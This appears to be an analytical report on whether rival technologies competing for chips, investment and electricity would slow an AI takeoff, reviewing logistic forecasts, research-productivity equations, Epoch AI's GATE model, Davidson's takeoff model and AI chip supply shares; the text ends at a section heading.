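The best-known claim that AI follows logistic curves leaves out competition between technologies. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI. The third curve, for deep learning, rises fastest in mid-2024 and flattens out between 2035 and 2040, near its ceiling of about 1,665 systems. A similar fit to the number of AI preprints also puts the fastest growth near the end of 2024. The paper concludes that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people and its progress accelerates out of control, is unlikely in the foreseeable future without a fundamental breakthrough.

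The sum of three curves matches the past very closely, and much better than a single exponential does. It scores 168.55 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, while the exponential scores 443.68 (lower is better). But the log-periodic power law, which forecasters usually use for growth that accelerates towards a critical date, scores 168.88, practically a tie. Because the two formulas fit about equally well, the data cannot show that AI is about to level off.

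The ceiling is also uncertain because the data end in 2023, before the estimated peak, and Mercure warns that fitting a logistic curve reliably requires data from beyond its steepest point. Separate fits for academia, industry and collaborations between them give third-wave ceilings that add up to about 1,190 systems, compared with 1,665 in the fit to the total. Systems from other kinds of developer might make up some of the difference. The three categories also peak earlier than the total, in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively.

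Even if the forecast proved correct, it would not be evidence that other technologies hold AI back. Jin and colleagues add the curves together without modeling any interaction between them, so no wave takes resources from another, and their model includes no rival product. They fit separate curves to the number of transistors in graphics chips and the number of internet users, and expect both to level off after 2035, but neither curve affects the one for AI.

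Two more years of counting would hardly test the forecast, because the fitted curve slows only slightly, from about 96 new systems a year at its peak to more than 90 in 2026. A count of systems is also a poor measure of takeoff, because it gives a minor model the same weight as one that can automate research.

Measures of ability provide a stronger test. METR estimates the length of software tasks, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete half the time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to AI capabilities from 2019 to 2025 and finds that they doubled about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's estimates and finds that growth peaked in June 2025.

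A logistic curve levels off at twice the height it has at its steepest point. The fit by Ge and colleagues therefore implied that task length would at most double from its mid-2025 level of roughly two hours. By late 2026, AI systems often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so this ceiling was far too low. Ge and colleagues had not presented the curve as a firm forecast and accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible.

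Their second model shows how such a curve can fail. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The first is steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. In a model like this, overall progress can look exponential for as long as new techniques take over from older ones. Anyone who forecasts a slowdown is therefore also forecasting that no further technique will arrive in time to prevent it.

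*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds a related pattern in research ideas. The number of active ideas follows a logistic curve whose ceiling rises with each breakthrough, but the number later falls below that ceiling. The paper tentatively suggests that ideas about large language models may already be starting to decline. If so, a shortage of promising ideas would be the limit, and taking chips from other industries would do little to fix it.

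### A model with electricity as prey

One older model does include a shared resource. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, treats the internet as a predator and electricity as its prey. He estimated that the internet and related technology used 2% of the world's electricity, and calculated that they would need all of it by about 2062. He concluded that a singularity was not achievable in the near future unless computers became more efficient.

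The date matches an increase of two percentage points a year, not the growth he assumed, in which stored data doubles every two years. If electricity use had doubled as quickly, the internet would have needed all the world's electricity by about 2024. This did not happen, because computers and storage became more efficient. The predator-prey equations also leave out how electricity markets respond. In the model, consumption only depletes the supply, but in reality paying customers give companies a reason to build more power stations.

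### Moving capacity and unknown coefficients

Lahoz-Beltra's mistake is an example of the main weakness of these models when people apply them to AI, which is that they assume a fixed carrying capacity. In reality, the capacity grows as factories expand, chips improve, and better software gets more out of each chip. The same assumption is common in forecasting. For example, the survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes a competition model with a constant market potential.

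When capacity grows, competition delays AI, whereas with fixed capacity it keeps AI permanently below the level it would otherwise reach. Suppose that in the case where both technologies settled near 67, both capacities instead grow 1.8-fold a year, the illustrative rate for AI compute once no share can rise further. If the two technologies have equal values of r and s, AI eventually grows 1.8-fold a year with or without the rival. The rival leaves it with a third less computing power at any given date, which at that growth rate is a delay of about eight months.

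The coefficients are unlikely to stay constant either. Escobido reports that ecologists have criticised the assumption that they are constant, and he uses a coefficient that changes as the technologies grow. For AI, the coefficient a would probably rise as AI's share of an input grows, because the remaining users become harder to outbid.

Researchers have hardly begun to estimate these coefficients for AI, and they could not do so from AI's growth record alone. In the example where the rival disappears, AI follows exactly the same path as a technology with no rival and half the growth rate, so a researcher who saw only AI's history could not tell which case applied. To measure the delay, the researcher would also need data on the rival, preferably from a period when its demand changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

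## How much does AI research slow when it has less compute?

In the ecological example with growing capacity, a rival left AI with a third less computing power at any given date. How much this would slow AI's improvement depends on how research turns chips into better software. A lab with a third fewer chips might make a third less progress or hardly any less.

### The research equation

Economists who study innovation often write the pace of progress as a product of two things, the amount of research under way and the level that the technology has already reached. Ord takes an equation of this kind, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and applies it to AI systems that do the research themselves. The amount of AI labour is the computing power C that runs the AI researchers, multiplied by the efficiency A of their software. If a better algorithm halves the computing that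 each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The equation becomes

Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here Ȧ is the rate at which software efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. (C now stands for compute; in the formula from Cunningham and colleagues it stood for capability.) The exponent λ measures how much extra research adds to progress. Ord's version caps it at one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

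If the exponent on A is exactly one, software efficiency grows exponentially. If it is above one, growth is faster than exponential because the growth rate rises as the software improves. This happens when λ is greater than β, meaning the additional AI researchers speed up research more than its growing difficulty slows it. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, but with β at 0.7, each doubling lowers it by 13%.

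Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which must exceed one for growth to accelerate. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although two of the three 90% intervals extend below one.

The equation leaves out human researchers and the chips that labs use for experiments. It also measures only efficiency, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research time to become more intelligent.

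### Losing a constant share of compute

If rivals always take the same fraction of the chips that AI research would otherwise have had, leaving a fraction f, the pace of progress at every level of A falls to f^λ of what it would have been. The exponent on A doesn't change, so growth that would have been faster than exponential still is, but A takes longer to reach any given level.

If λ is 0.5, losing half of the compute cuts the pace of research to 71% of what it was, so progress that would have taken 12 months takes 17. The table shows how long the same progress takes for other values.

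| Compute lost | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4 months | 12.6 months | 13.3 months |
| One third | 13.6 months | 14.7 months | 18 months |
| Half | 14.8 months | 17 months | 24 months |

These figures hold the stock of chips fixed, and the delays would be shorter if the stock were growing.

Nobody knows λ well. Chan and colleagues average published estimates and get 1.40, which is above Ord's limit and would mean that researchers help one another more than they hinder one another. Using that value and holding compute fixed, they calculate that progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after AI fully automates research. With half the compute, the same software improvement would take 45 months.

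Historical growth rates aren't enough to determine how much a chip shortage would slow AI research. The slowdown depends on λ, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that a period of steady growth reveals the ratio r, which indicates whether progress would accelerate, but not λ by itself.

### A shortage that worsens as AI improves

Competition could do more than lengthen the climb if AI research lost further compute each time the software improved. The calculation below is an extension of Ord's equation, not a published result. Let research compute fall in proportion to A^(−h). If h is 0.1, for example, each doubling of software efficiency costs AI research about 7% of its compute. Substituting this into the equation gives

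Ȧ ∝ A^(1 + λ − β − λh)

Growth is now faster than exponential only if h is below 1 − β/λ, which equals 1 − 1/r. The next table shows how severe the loss would have to be to stop the acceleration, using Tadepalli's central estimate of r (1.07) and the two ends of the range that Chan and colleagues cite.

| r | Value of h that stops acceleration | Compute lost per doubling of efficiency | Compute left after ten doublings |
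|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 0.07 | 4% | 64% |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 11% | 31% |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 28% | 4% |

If r is only just above one, a modest loss of chips is enough to stop the acceleration, but if r is close to two, research would have to lose nearly all of its chips. A smaller loss can still weaken the acceleration. In the example from Chan and colleagues, setting h to 0.1 would lengthen the time until growth is ten times faster from about 17 months to about 25.

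A lab's research compute is most likely to fall because of demand from its own customers. As AI improves, an hour of its work becomes worth more, so a lab may earn more by selling that hour than by using it for research. Better AI could also create new uses for chips in robotics or drug design, and governments might requisition some for defence. Other industries are less likely to reduce a lab's research compute during a short takeoff, since they can't take chips that the lab has already installed.

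The revenue loop works in the opposite direction. If it adds to research compute as AI improves, h is negative and growth accelerates more strongly. Labs have also been moving compute towards automated researchers as the models improve. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share left for other research, such as experiments, must therefore have fallen.

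### The time for one round of improvement

In Ord's equation, improvement is continuous and each gain takes effect at once, so any exponent above one takes A to infinity in finite time. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, and Ord shows that the outcome depends on how long each round takes (the generation time).

To show why it matters, he uses a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The total is finite only because the doublings shorten quickly enough. If the tenth doubling took a tenth of a year and the hundredth took a hundredth, the total time would grow without limit. Only finitely many doublings could then happen before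 any given date, so the speed would stay finite.

Ord doubts that developers could bring the generation time anywhere near zero. They can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but better methods of large-scale training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a three-month run, an 18-month takeoff would have time for only six rounds. To make its software 1,000 times more efficient in that time, a lab would have to improve it 3.2-fold in each round. Labs can avoid part of this wait by continuing to train an existing model instead of starting again, though it is unclear how much of the wait this can remove.

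Even with a minimum generation time, growth could be faster than exponential, because each round might multiply efficiency by more than the last. Ord finds it plausible that each round would instead add about the same percentage. Growth would then accelerate while the rounds were getting shorter, become a very fast exponential once they reached their minimum length, and eventually level off. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

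Extra chips can shorten the parts of a round that the lab can divide among them, but not the steps that have to happen one after another. If such steps take up most of a round, losing chips to other industries does little to lengthen it.

### When chips and researchers cannot replace each other

The equation gives compute only one job, which is to run AI researchers. Labs also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often represent two inputs of this kind with a constant-elasticity function:

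F = [γ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the effective amount of research, which takes the place of AI labour in the equation. K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes. A lab short of chips can compensate with more research labour, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models. If σ is below one, they are complements. Each additional researcher contributes less than the last, and compute eventually limits progress. If σ is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

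Small differences in σ can greatly change how much extra research labour speeds up progress. In an example from Forethought, σ is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Giving labour and compute equal weights produces roughly this ceiling, which would be only twofold at σ = 0.5 but more than 500-fold at σ = 0.9. So even if labour and compute are complements, AI might improve a great deal before the ceiling has much effect.

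Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for growth when AI can replace human researchers and compute is fixed. Their results, in terms of λ and β, are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Exponent on A in the long run | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | 1 + λ − β | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly one | 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Below one | 1 − β | β is negative |

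A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI. The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. If compute and labour have equal weights, r must exceed two, which is higher than any of the central estimates in the table of values for h.

The elasticity matters less for the direct effect of a shortage. If AI does all the research and rivals take half of the chips for experiments and half of those that run AI researchers, F falls by half whatever σ is. With λ at 0.5, the pace again falls to 71%. If people still do some of the research, the loss is smaller because the shortage doesn't reduce their labor.

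The value of σ affects how long the takeoff remains exposed to competition. If labour and compute are substitutes, a software-only takeoff could be over before rival technologies had much effect on the supply of new chips. If they are complements, software progress eventually slows to a pace set by the growth of research compute, which gives rival technologies more time to affect the takeoff.

### Two estimates from the same labs

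Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how labs responded to prices, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a lab that minimises its costs will use more compute per employee. Compute and staff are substitutes if a 1% change in their relative price changes that ratio by more than 1%, and complements if it changes the ratio by less.

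The data cover 27 combinations of lab and year. In the simpler version, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute appear to be strong substitutes. The other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

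The answers differ because the two versions measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a single calculation, which fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. Labs bought much more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace people. The other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, yet wages made up a shrinking share of labs' spending. Labs kept paying for large experiments even though researchers had become relatively cheaper, which suggests that hiring more people could not replace those experiments.

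For their frontier-experiment estimate, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio had stayed constant over time, but there is little evidence that it did.

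The other estimate is also fragile. Restricting the data to 2020 and later reduces it from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. A different way of calculating compute prices reduces it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below one would make labour and compute complements. The standard error of the 0.89 estimate is 0.10, so the data can't show whether the true value is above or below one.

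Suppose the frontier-experiment version is right, and a shortage forces a lab to halve both its largest training run and its research compute. The lab can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each one needs half the compute. The shortage would mainly reduce the size of the lab's models and the number of AI researchers it could run, rather than the number of ideas it could test.

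### Replies and newer estimates

Epoch AI, in a passage quoted by Forethought, says that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that this should count as evidence about AI research. People who expect a fast software takeoff reply by pointing to the history of AI. By one rough reckoning, compute for experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, research labour should have become a severe bottleneck, but it doesn't seem to have. This reply works well against the raw-compute version of the argument but less well against the frontier-experiment version, because the compute needed for each large experiment rose along with the supply.

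Chan, Davidson and their colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But labs already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and automated researchers might do this better or find improvements that need few experiments or none.

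A newer estimate, from Tadepalli in October 2026, doesn't resolve the dispute. The model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much research a given amount of compute can produce on those tasks). Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same chips over more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress.

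Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Its returns are 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this is not a probability. The elasticity between tasks, which the model sets at 0.61, accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45%. The model leaves out experiments, and its elasticity describes how well automated tasks can make up for those that people still do, so the 2% figure is not evidence that a shortage of experimental compute would be harmless.

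All these estimates of r may be too high if chips are scarce. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues point out that some algorithms, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. These innovations made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700 to that gain, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6.

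If future algorithms, like past ones, work best at large scale, having less compute would both slow the search for better algorithms and make the ones labs do find less useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until the lab has enough compute for larger training runs. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that labs may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and might look for different ones if they stopped expecting that.

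Some forecasters still expect a large software takeoff. Forethought's simulation with fixed compute gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It assumes that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* also predicts that gains will shrink as software approaches the theoretical limit of its hardware, but suggests that rapid progress could continue for a while if today's systems are far below that limit.

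Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and measure how much progress each team makes. Using AI agents instead of staff would make this cheaper. Labs could also ask their research managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both, which would be cheaper still. If managers expected little extra progress from doubling either alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements.

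## What do economy-wide models say about competing investments?

The amount of compute available for AI research depends partly on how much money is spent on chips instead of other things. Economy-wide models calculate this spending rather than assuming it. They divide the world's annual output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as factories, houses and roads), chips, and research.

In these models, money goes wherever another dollar earns most. Suppose another dollar of chips would return 20% a year and another dollar of factories 8%. Investors would move money from factories into chips. Each additional chip would earn less than the last, while factories would become scarcer and more profitable. Investors would stop moving money once both returned, say, 12%. Economists call the resulting fall in factory investment crowding out. Investment in chips can also be crowded out if the money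 would earn more elsewhere.

### From investment to automation in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model (short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) applies this logic to the world economy. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), imagines a single planner who divides each year's output Y:

consumption + I_K + I_Q + I_H + I_S ≤ Y

I_K is investment in ordinary capital, and I_Q is investment in compute, including chip factories and data centres. I_H and I_S are investment in hardware and software research. The planner chooses the split that maximizes the value of consumption over many decades, giving less weight to later years. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, points out that companies bidding against one another would produce the same result if markets were sufficiently complete, apart from the benefits of research that spill over to others.

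Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Software improvements apply to every installed chip, but hardware improvements apply only to new ones. About 30% of the chip stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. Some of the compute trains AI systems, and larger training runs let AI do more of the economy's tasks. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated and reaches 100% when a training run uses about 3 × 10³⁶ effective operations. Each of the last six tenfold increases in training compute before that point automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

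The remaining compute runs AI workers on the tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and because tasks are complements, the ones that only people can do hold back total output. Total effective labour T, from people and AI, then combines with ordinary capital K:

Y ∝ T^0.65 × K^0.35

Higher output gives the planner more to invest, and the cycle repeats.

This last step means AI raises the return on ordinary capital that competes with it for investment. If labour grew tenfold while the number of factories stayed the same, output would rise about 4.5-fold, and so would the return on another factory. The planner may put chips ahead of factories for a while, but the more AI workers there are, the more output is lost by leaving them short of equipment.

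### Adjustment costs as a stand-in for scarce factories

Nothing so far stops the planner from buying decades' worth of chips in one year. GATE discourages this with adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. Let g be the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Compared with a very slow expansion, the average cost of each added unit is higher by the factor

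[(1 + τg)^χ − 1] / (χτg)

The timescale τ is roughly how long an expansion takes without severe extra costs, and χ determines how steeply costs rise for faster expansions. τ defaults to two years because chip factories have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. χ defaults to 4, a judgement about how hard the chip supply chain is to expand. The formula for ordinary capital makes costs rise less steeply. The table shows the cost of each added unit as a multiple of its cost in a very slow expansion.

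| Added in a year, relative to existing stock | Ordinary capital | Compute, χ = 3 | Compute, χ = 4 (default) | Compute, χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 2 | 10 | 39 | 156 |

The formula also implies a supply elasticity. When the number of new chips equals the existing stock, a 1% higher price for the last chip raises the number of new chips by about 0.5% at the default setting, 0.75% if χ is 3, and 0.4% if χ is 5.

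This one formula represents chip factories, the machines inside them, power stations and everything else that takes time to build. The technical paper acknowledges that electricity and advanced chip manufacturing could limit growth in ways the formula doesn't capture. Golub asks for a better explanation of why adjustment costs take the form they do.

Other technologies don't appear in the formula. A user of the model could represent them by making expansion harder, for example by doubling τ to four years, the top of GATE's range. A budget that would have added 100% to the stock of compute would then add only 64%. But the higher cost would apply in every year, however much AI developers offered to pay, so the model couldn't show when phone makers or power companies would be outbid.

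The technical paper suggests that users try severe adjustment costs. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) instead reports on three other frictions. The first, that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, barely changes the planner's initial investment. Adding the second, a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, cuts initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The third prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI automates their old ones. With all three, the world economy still grows 12% a year by the time AI has automated 40% of tasks.

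### A planner that spends too much

GATE's default planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), says that the planner diverts much of the money for compute from ordinary capital, long before AI produces much in return. The planner does this because full automation would let AI capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year.

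Actual spending is far lower, at almost 1% of world output in 2026. Even in the United States, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking was only 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Potlogea and Ho offer several possible reasons for the gap, including expected regulation and the cost of robots for physical tasks, but say they can't identify the main one. Epoch AI describes the model's outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

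The planner's spending also shows how adjustment costs work in GATE. At the default starting values, spending $200 billion on hardware adds about 130% to the stock of compute in a year. Spending the whole $25 trillion on hardware, 125 times as much, would add only about four times as much compute. AI can therefore crowd out a lot of other investment and gain little from it, because money can't be turned into chips quickly enough. If the real economy is similar, leaving more money for other industries would slow AI much less than leaving them more factory capacity would.

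GATE is less informative about takeoff itself. It includes only tasks that people do today, so automation stops at 100%, and it doesn't represent AI that does those tasks far better than people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, considers this a fatal flaw. He adds that AI doesn't seem to speed up the building of chip factories in GATE, and that the model doesn't separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and running AI. Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE can't produce the kind of software explosion that AI researchers usually describe. GATE mainly models the years before takeoff, when developers build up the stock of chips they will have when it begins.

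### Davidson's model and the limit on chip shares

GATE adapts its link between compute and automation from the model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Most of that period also comes before AI far exceeds people.

The size of the largest training run determines what AI can do in Davidson's model:

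effective compute in the run = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

In a simplified version of the model, where AI doesn't yet help with research, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude). Once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's AI chips, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). Covering the whole distance takes eight years.

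The same progress would take ten years if the share could not rise, and just under six if it could rise without limit. Davidson's figures imply that the share rises about sixfold before reaching its ceiling. If other users kept enough chips to halve that ceiling, the progress would take about nine months longer. The delay would probably be shorter if AI were already speeding up research when the share stopped rising.

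The full model adds that feedback and further bottlenecks. The bottlenecks lengthen takeoff to 12 years when people do all the research, but letting AI automate some of the research and the wider economy cuts this to five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5.

The fastest simulated takeoffs depend heavily on reallocating chips. Takeoffs of less than a year come mostly from cases where full automation needs little extra compute and the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. A developer can then get much of the extra compute by taking a larger share. Competition for chips would therefore do most to rule out very fast takeoffs, and would matter less to a takeoff that already takes a decade.

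Davidson expects AI to take less than a year to go from matching professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to far exceeding them, mostly through better software. That would leave little time for competition from other industries to affect the pace.

Davidson's newer simulations at Forethought hold compute fixed, which removes competition for new chips by assumption. GATE keeps the growing stock of chips from his earlier model, but has a planner choose investment instead of assuming how fast it rises. Greenblatt thinks GATE better represents how revenue from AI pays for chip factories, but GATE's 95th-percentile scenario is much slower than the takeoff he considers most likely.

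### Conditions for runaway growth

Neither model gives a general rule for when limited resources prevent runaway growth. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for such rules. They write the growth of capability I as a function of compute, data, energy and capital, and ask when it could become infinite at a finite date. One sufficient condition is that

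İ ≥ k I^p, with p > 1

Here İ is the rate at which capability grows, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Starting from a capability of I₀, growth becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1 − p) / [k(p − 1)]

If I₀ is 1, p is 1.5 and k is 0.5 per year, the limit is four years. A rival that permanently halved k would delay the runaway to eight years but wouldn't prevent it, and the same is true of a constant loss of compute in Ord's equation. To prevent the runaway, competition would have to weaken the feedback until p was one or less.

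The framework has a similar condition for money. Runaway growth in AI investment is possible only if the capital is already large enough and returns increase with scale, so that doubling the capital more than doubles what it adds. Limits on power, memory and bandwidth can rule out infinite growth even when the other conditions hold.

These results are about whether capability becomes infinite at a finite date, and a fast takeoff requires much less than that. If p is exactly one, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date, but it could still grow tenfold a year and reach 1,000 times its starting level in three years. A cap on electricity might likewise allow an enormous increase in capability before it had any effect.

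As a test, Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from data, but the estimate depends on how capability is measured. A measure that doubles every year gives a p of one, while its logarithm rises by a constant amount each year and gives a p of zero. They list the choice of measure among the framework's limitations. Competition from other industries could enter their equations only indirectly, through a lower k or a tighter limit on resources.

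### Separate stocks of AI and ordinary capital

In some newer models, firms own separate stocks of AI capital and ordinary capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) describes one with two generations, workers and retirees. Workers' savings fund both kinds of capital, which firms combine with labour.

When AI technology improves in this model, the returns on both kinds of capital rise, but the return on AI capital rises most. Firms shift investment from ordinary capital to AI, and output jumps, then gradually returns towards its old path. Competition for savings therefore holds back ordinary investment more than AI investment, though AI firms also pay more for financing. We can partly test this prediction against observed interest rates.

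Yango also models people living longer and therefore saving more for retirement. This increases the supply of capital and lowers returns, so an ageing population could weaken the competition for money. The model is of little use for estimating takeoff speed, because it takes AI improvement as given, assumes that the improvement fades, and includes no feedback from AI to AI research.

### What a missing rival technology changes

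The four models differ in what AI has to share and with whom.

| Model | Shared inputs | How rivals appear | Does supply respond to price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | World output | Consumption and ordinary capital compete for output; other users of chip factories appear only through the cost formula | It has no market prices, but faster expansion costs more per chip |
| Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy | The world's AI chips, output and research spending | As the share of chips that the largest training run can't take | Research lowers the cost of compute; a price rise from heavy demand appears only in a footnote |
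| Jafari and colleagues | Compute, data, energy and capital | As limits on resources | No |
| Yango | Household savings | Ordinary capital is explicit | Savings respond to returns; chips have no separate market |

None of the four models includes a second technology that keeps improving and competes with AI for inputs. GATE holds productivity outside AI constant, so a factory becomes more valuable only because AI supplies more labour for it. If batteries, robots or medical equipment were improving quickly on their own, they would attract investment that GATE allocates to AI.

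Omitting progress outside AI doesn't necessarily make the models too optimistic about AI, because that progress would also enlarge the economy. Suppose that AI receives $3 trillion of a $5 trillion investment budget, and that the return on each use is inversely proportional to the amount invested in it. If other technologies became 50% more productive, AI would receive only $2.5 trillion. But if the same improvements raised total investment by 20%, to $6 trillion, AI would again receive $3 trillion. Epoch AI notes that including progress outside AI would make GATE's economy grow faster.

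During a takeoff of a year or two, AI could still lose investment to a rival technology before benefiting from the larger economy that technology would bring. Investors can fund the rival as soon as they expect profits, but output rises only after companies have built and installed the new equipment.

The effect also depends on which input the rival technology uses. Cheaper batteries might compete with AI for investors' money but still speed it up by making data centres easier to power. A new consumer device that needed advanced chips would compete with AI for factory capacity and probably slow it down, even if the device made the economy larger. Models that combine all output into one pool treat the two alike.

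## Who gives way when AI and other products need the same chips?

AI and consumer electronics compete most directly for capacity at chip factories. An AI processor needs leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, all of which are scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints the circuits that do the calculations onto leading-edge wafers. HBM, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to those circuits. TSMC then joins the circuits and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS, which places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows.

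Phone and PC processors come from the same leading-edge production lines as AI processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) goes almost entirely into AI chips, but its makers produce it on the same lines as ordinary memory for phones and PCs. Of the three kinds of production capacity, only advanced packaging has hardly any buyers outside AI.

Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. The last column applies the share rule, under which a user can grow to at most 100% of supply.

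| Component | Share used by the four designers | Most that reallocation could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | about 12% | 8-fold |
| HBM | over 90% | 1.1-fold |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 1.1-fold |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, which lowered the four designers' share of it to between 80% and 85%, and HBM became the bottleneck. The designers already had nearly all the supply of both components, so they had to wait for new capacity. Wafers constrained AI companies less because they could outbid other customers for them.

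### Two estimates of AI's share of wafers

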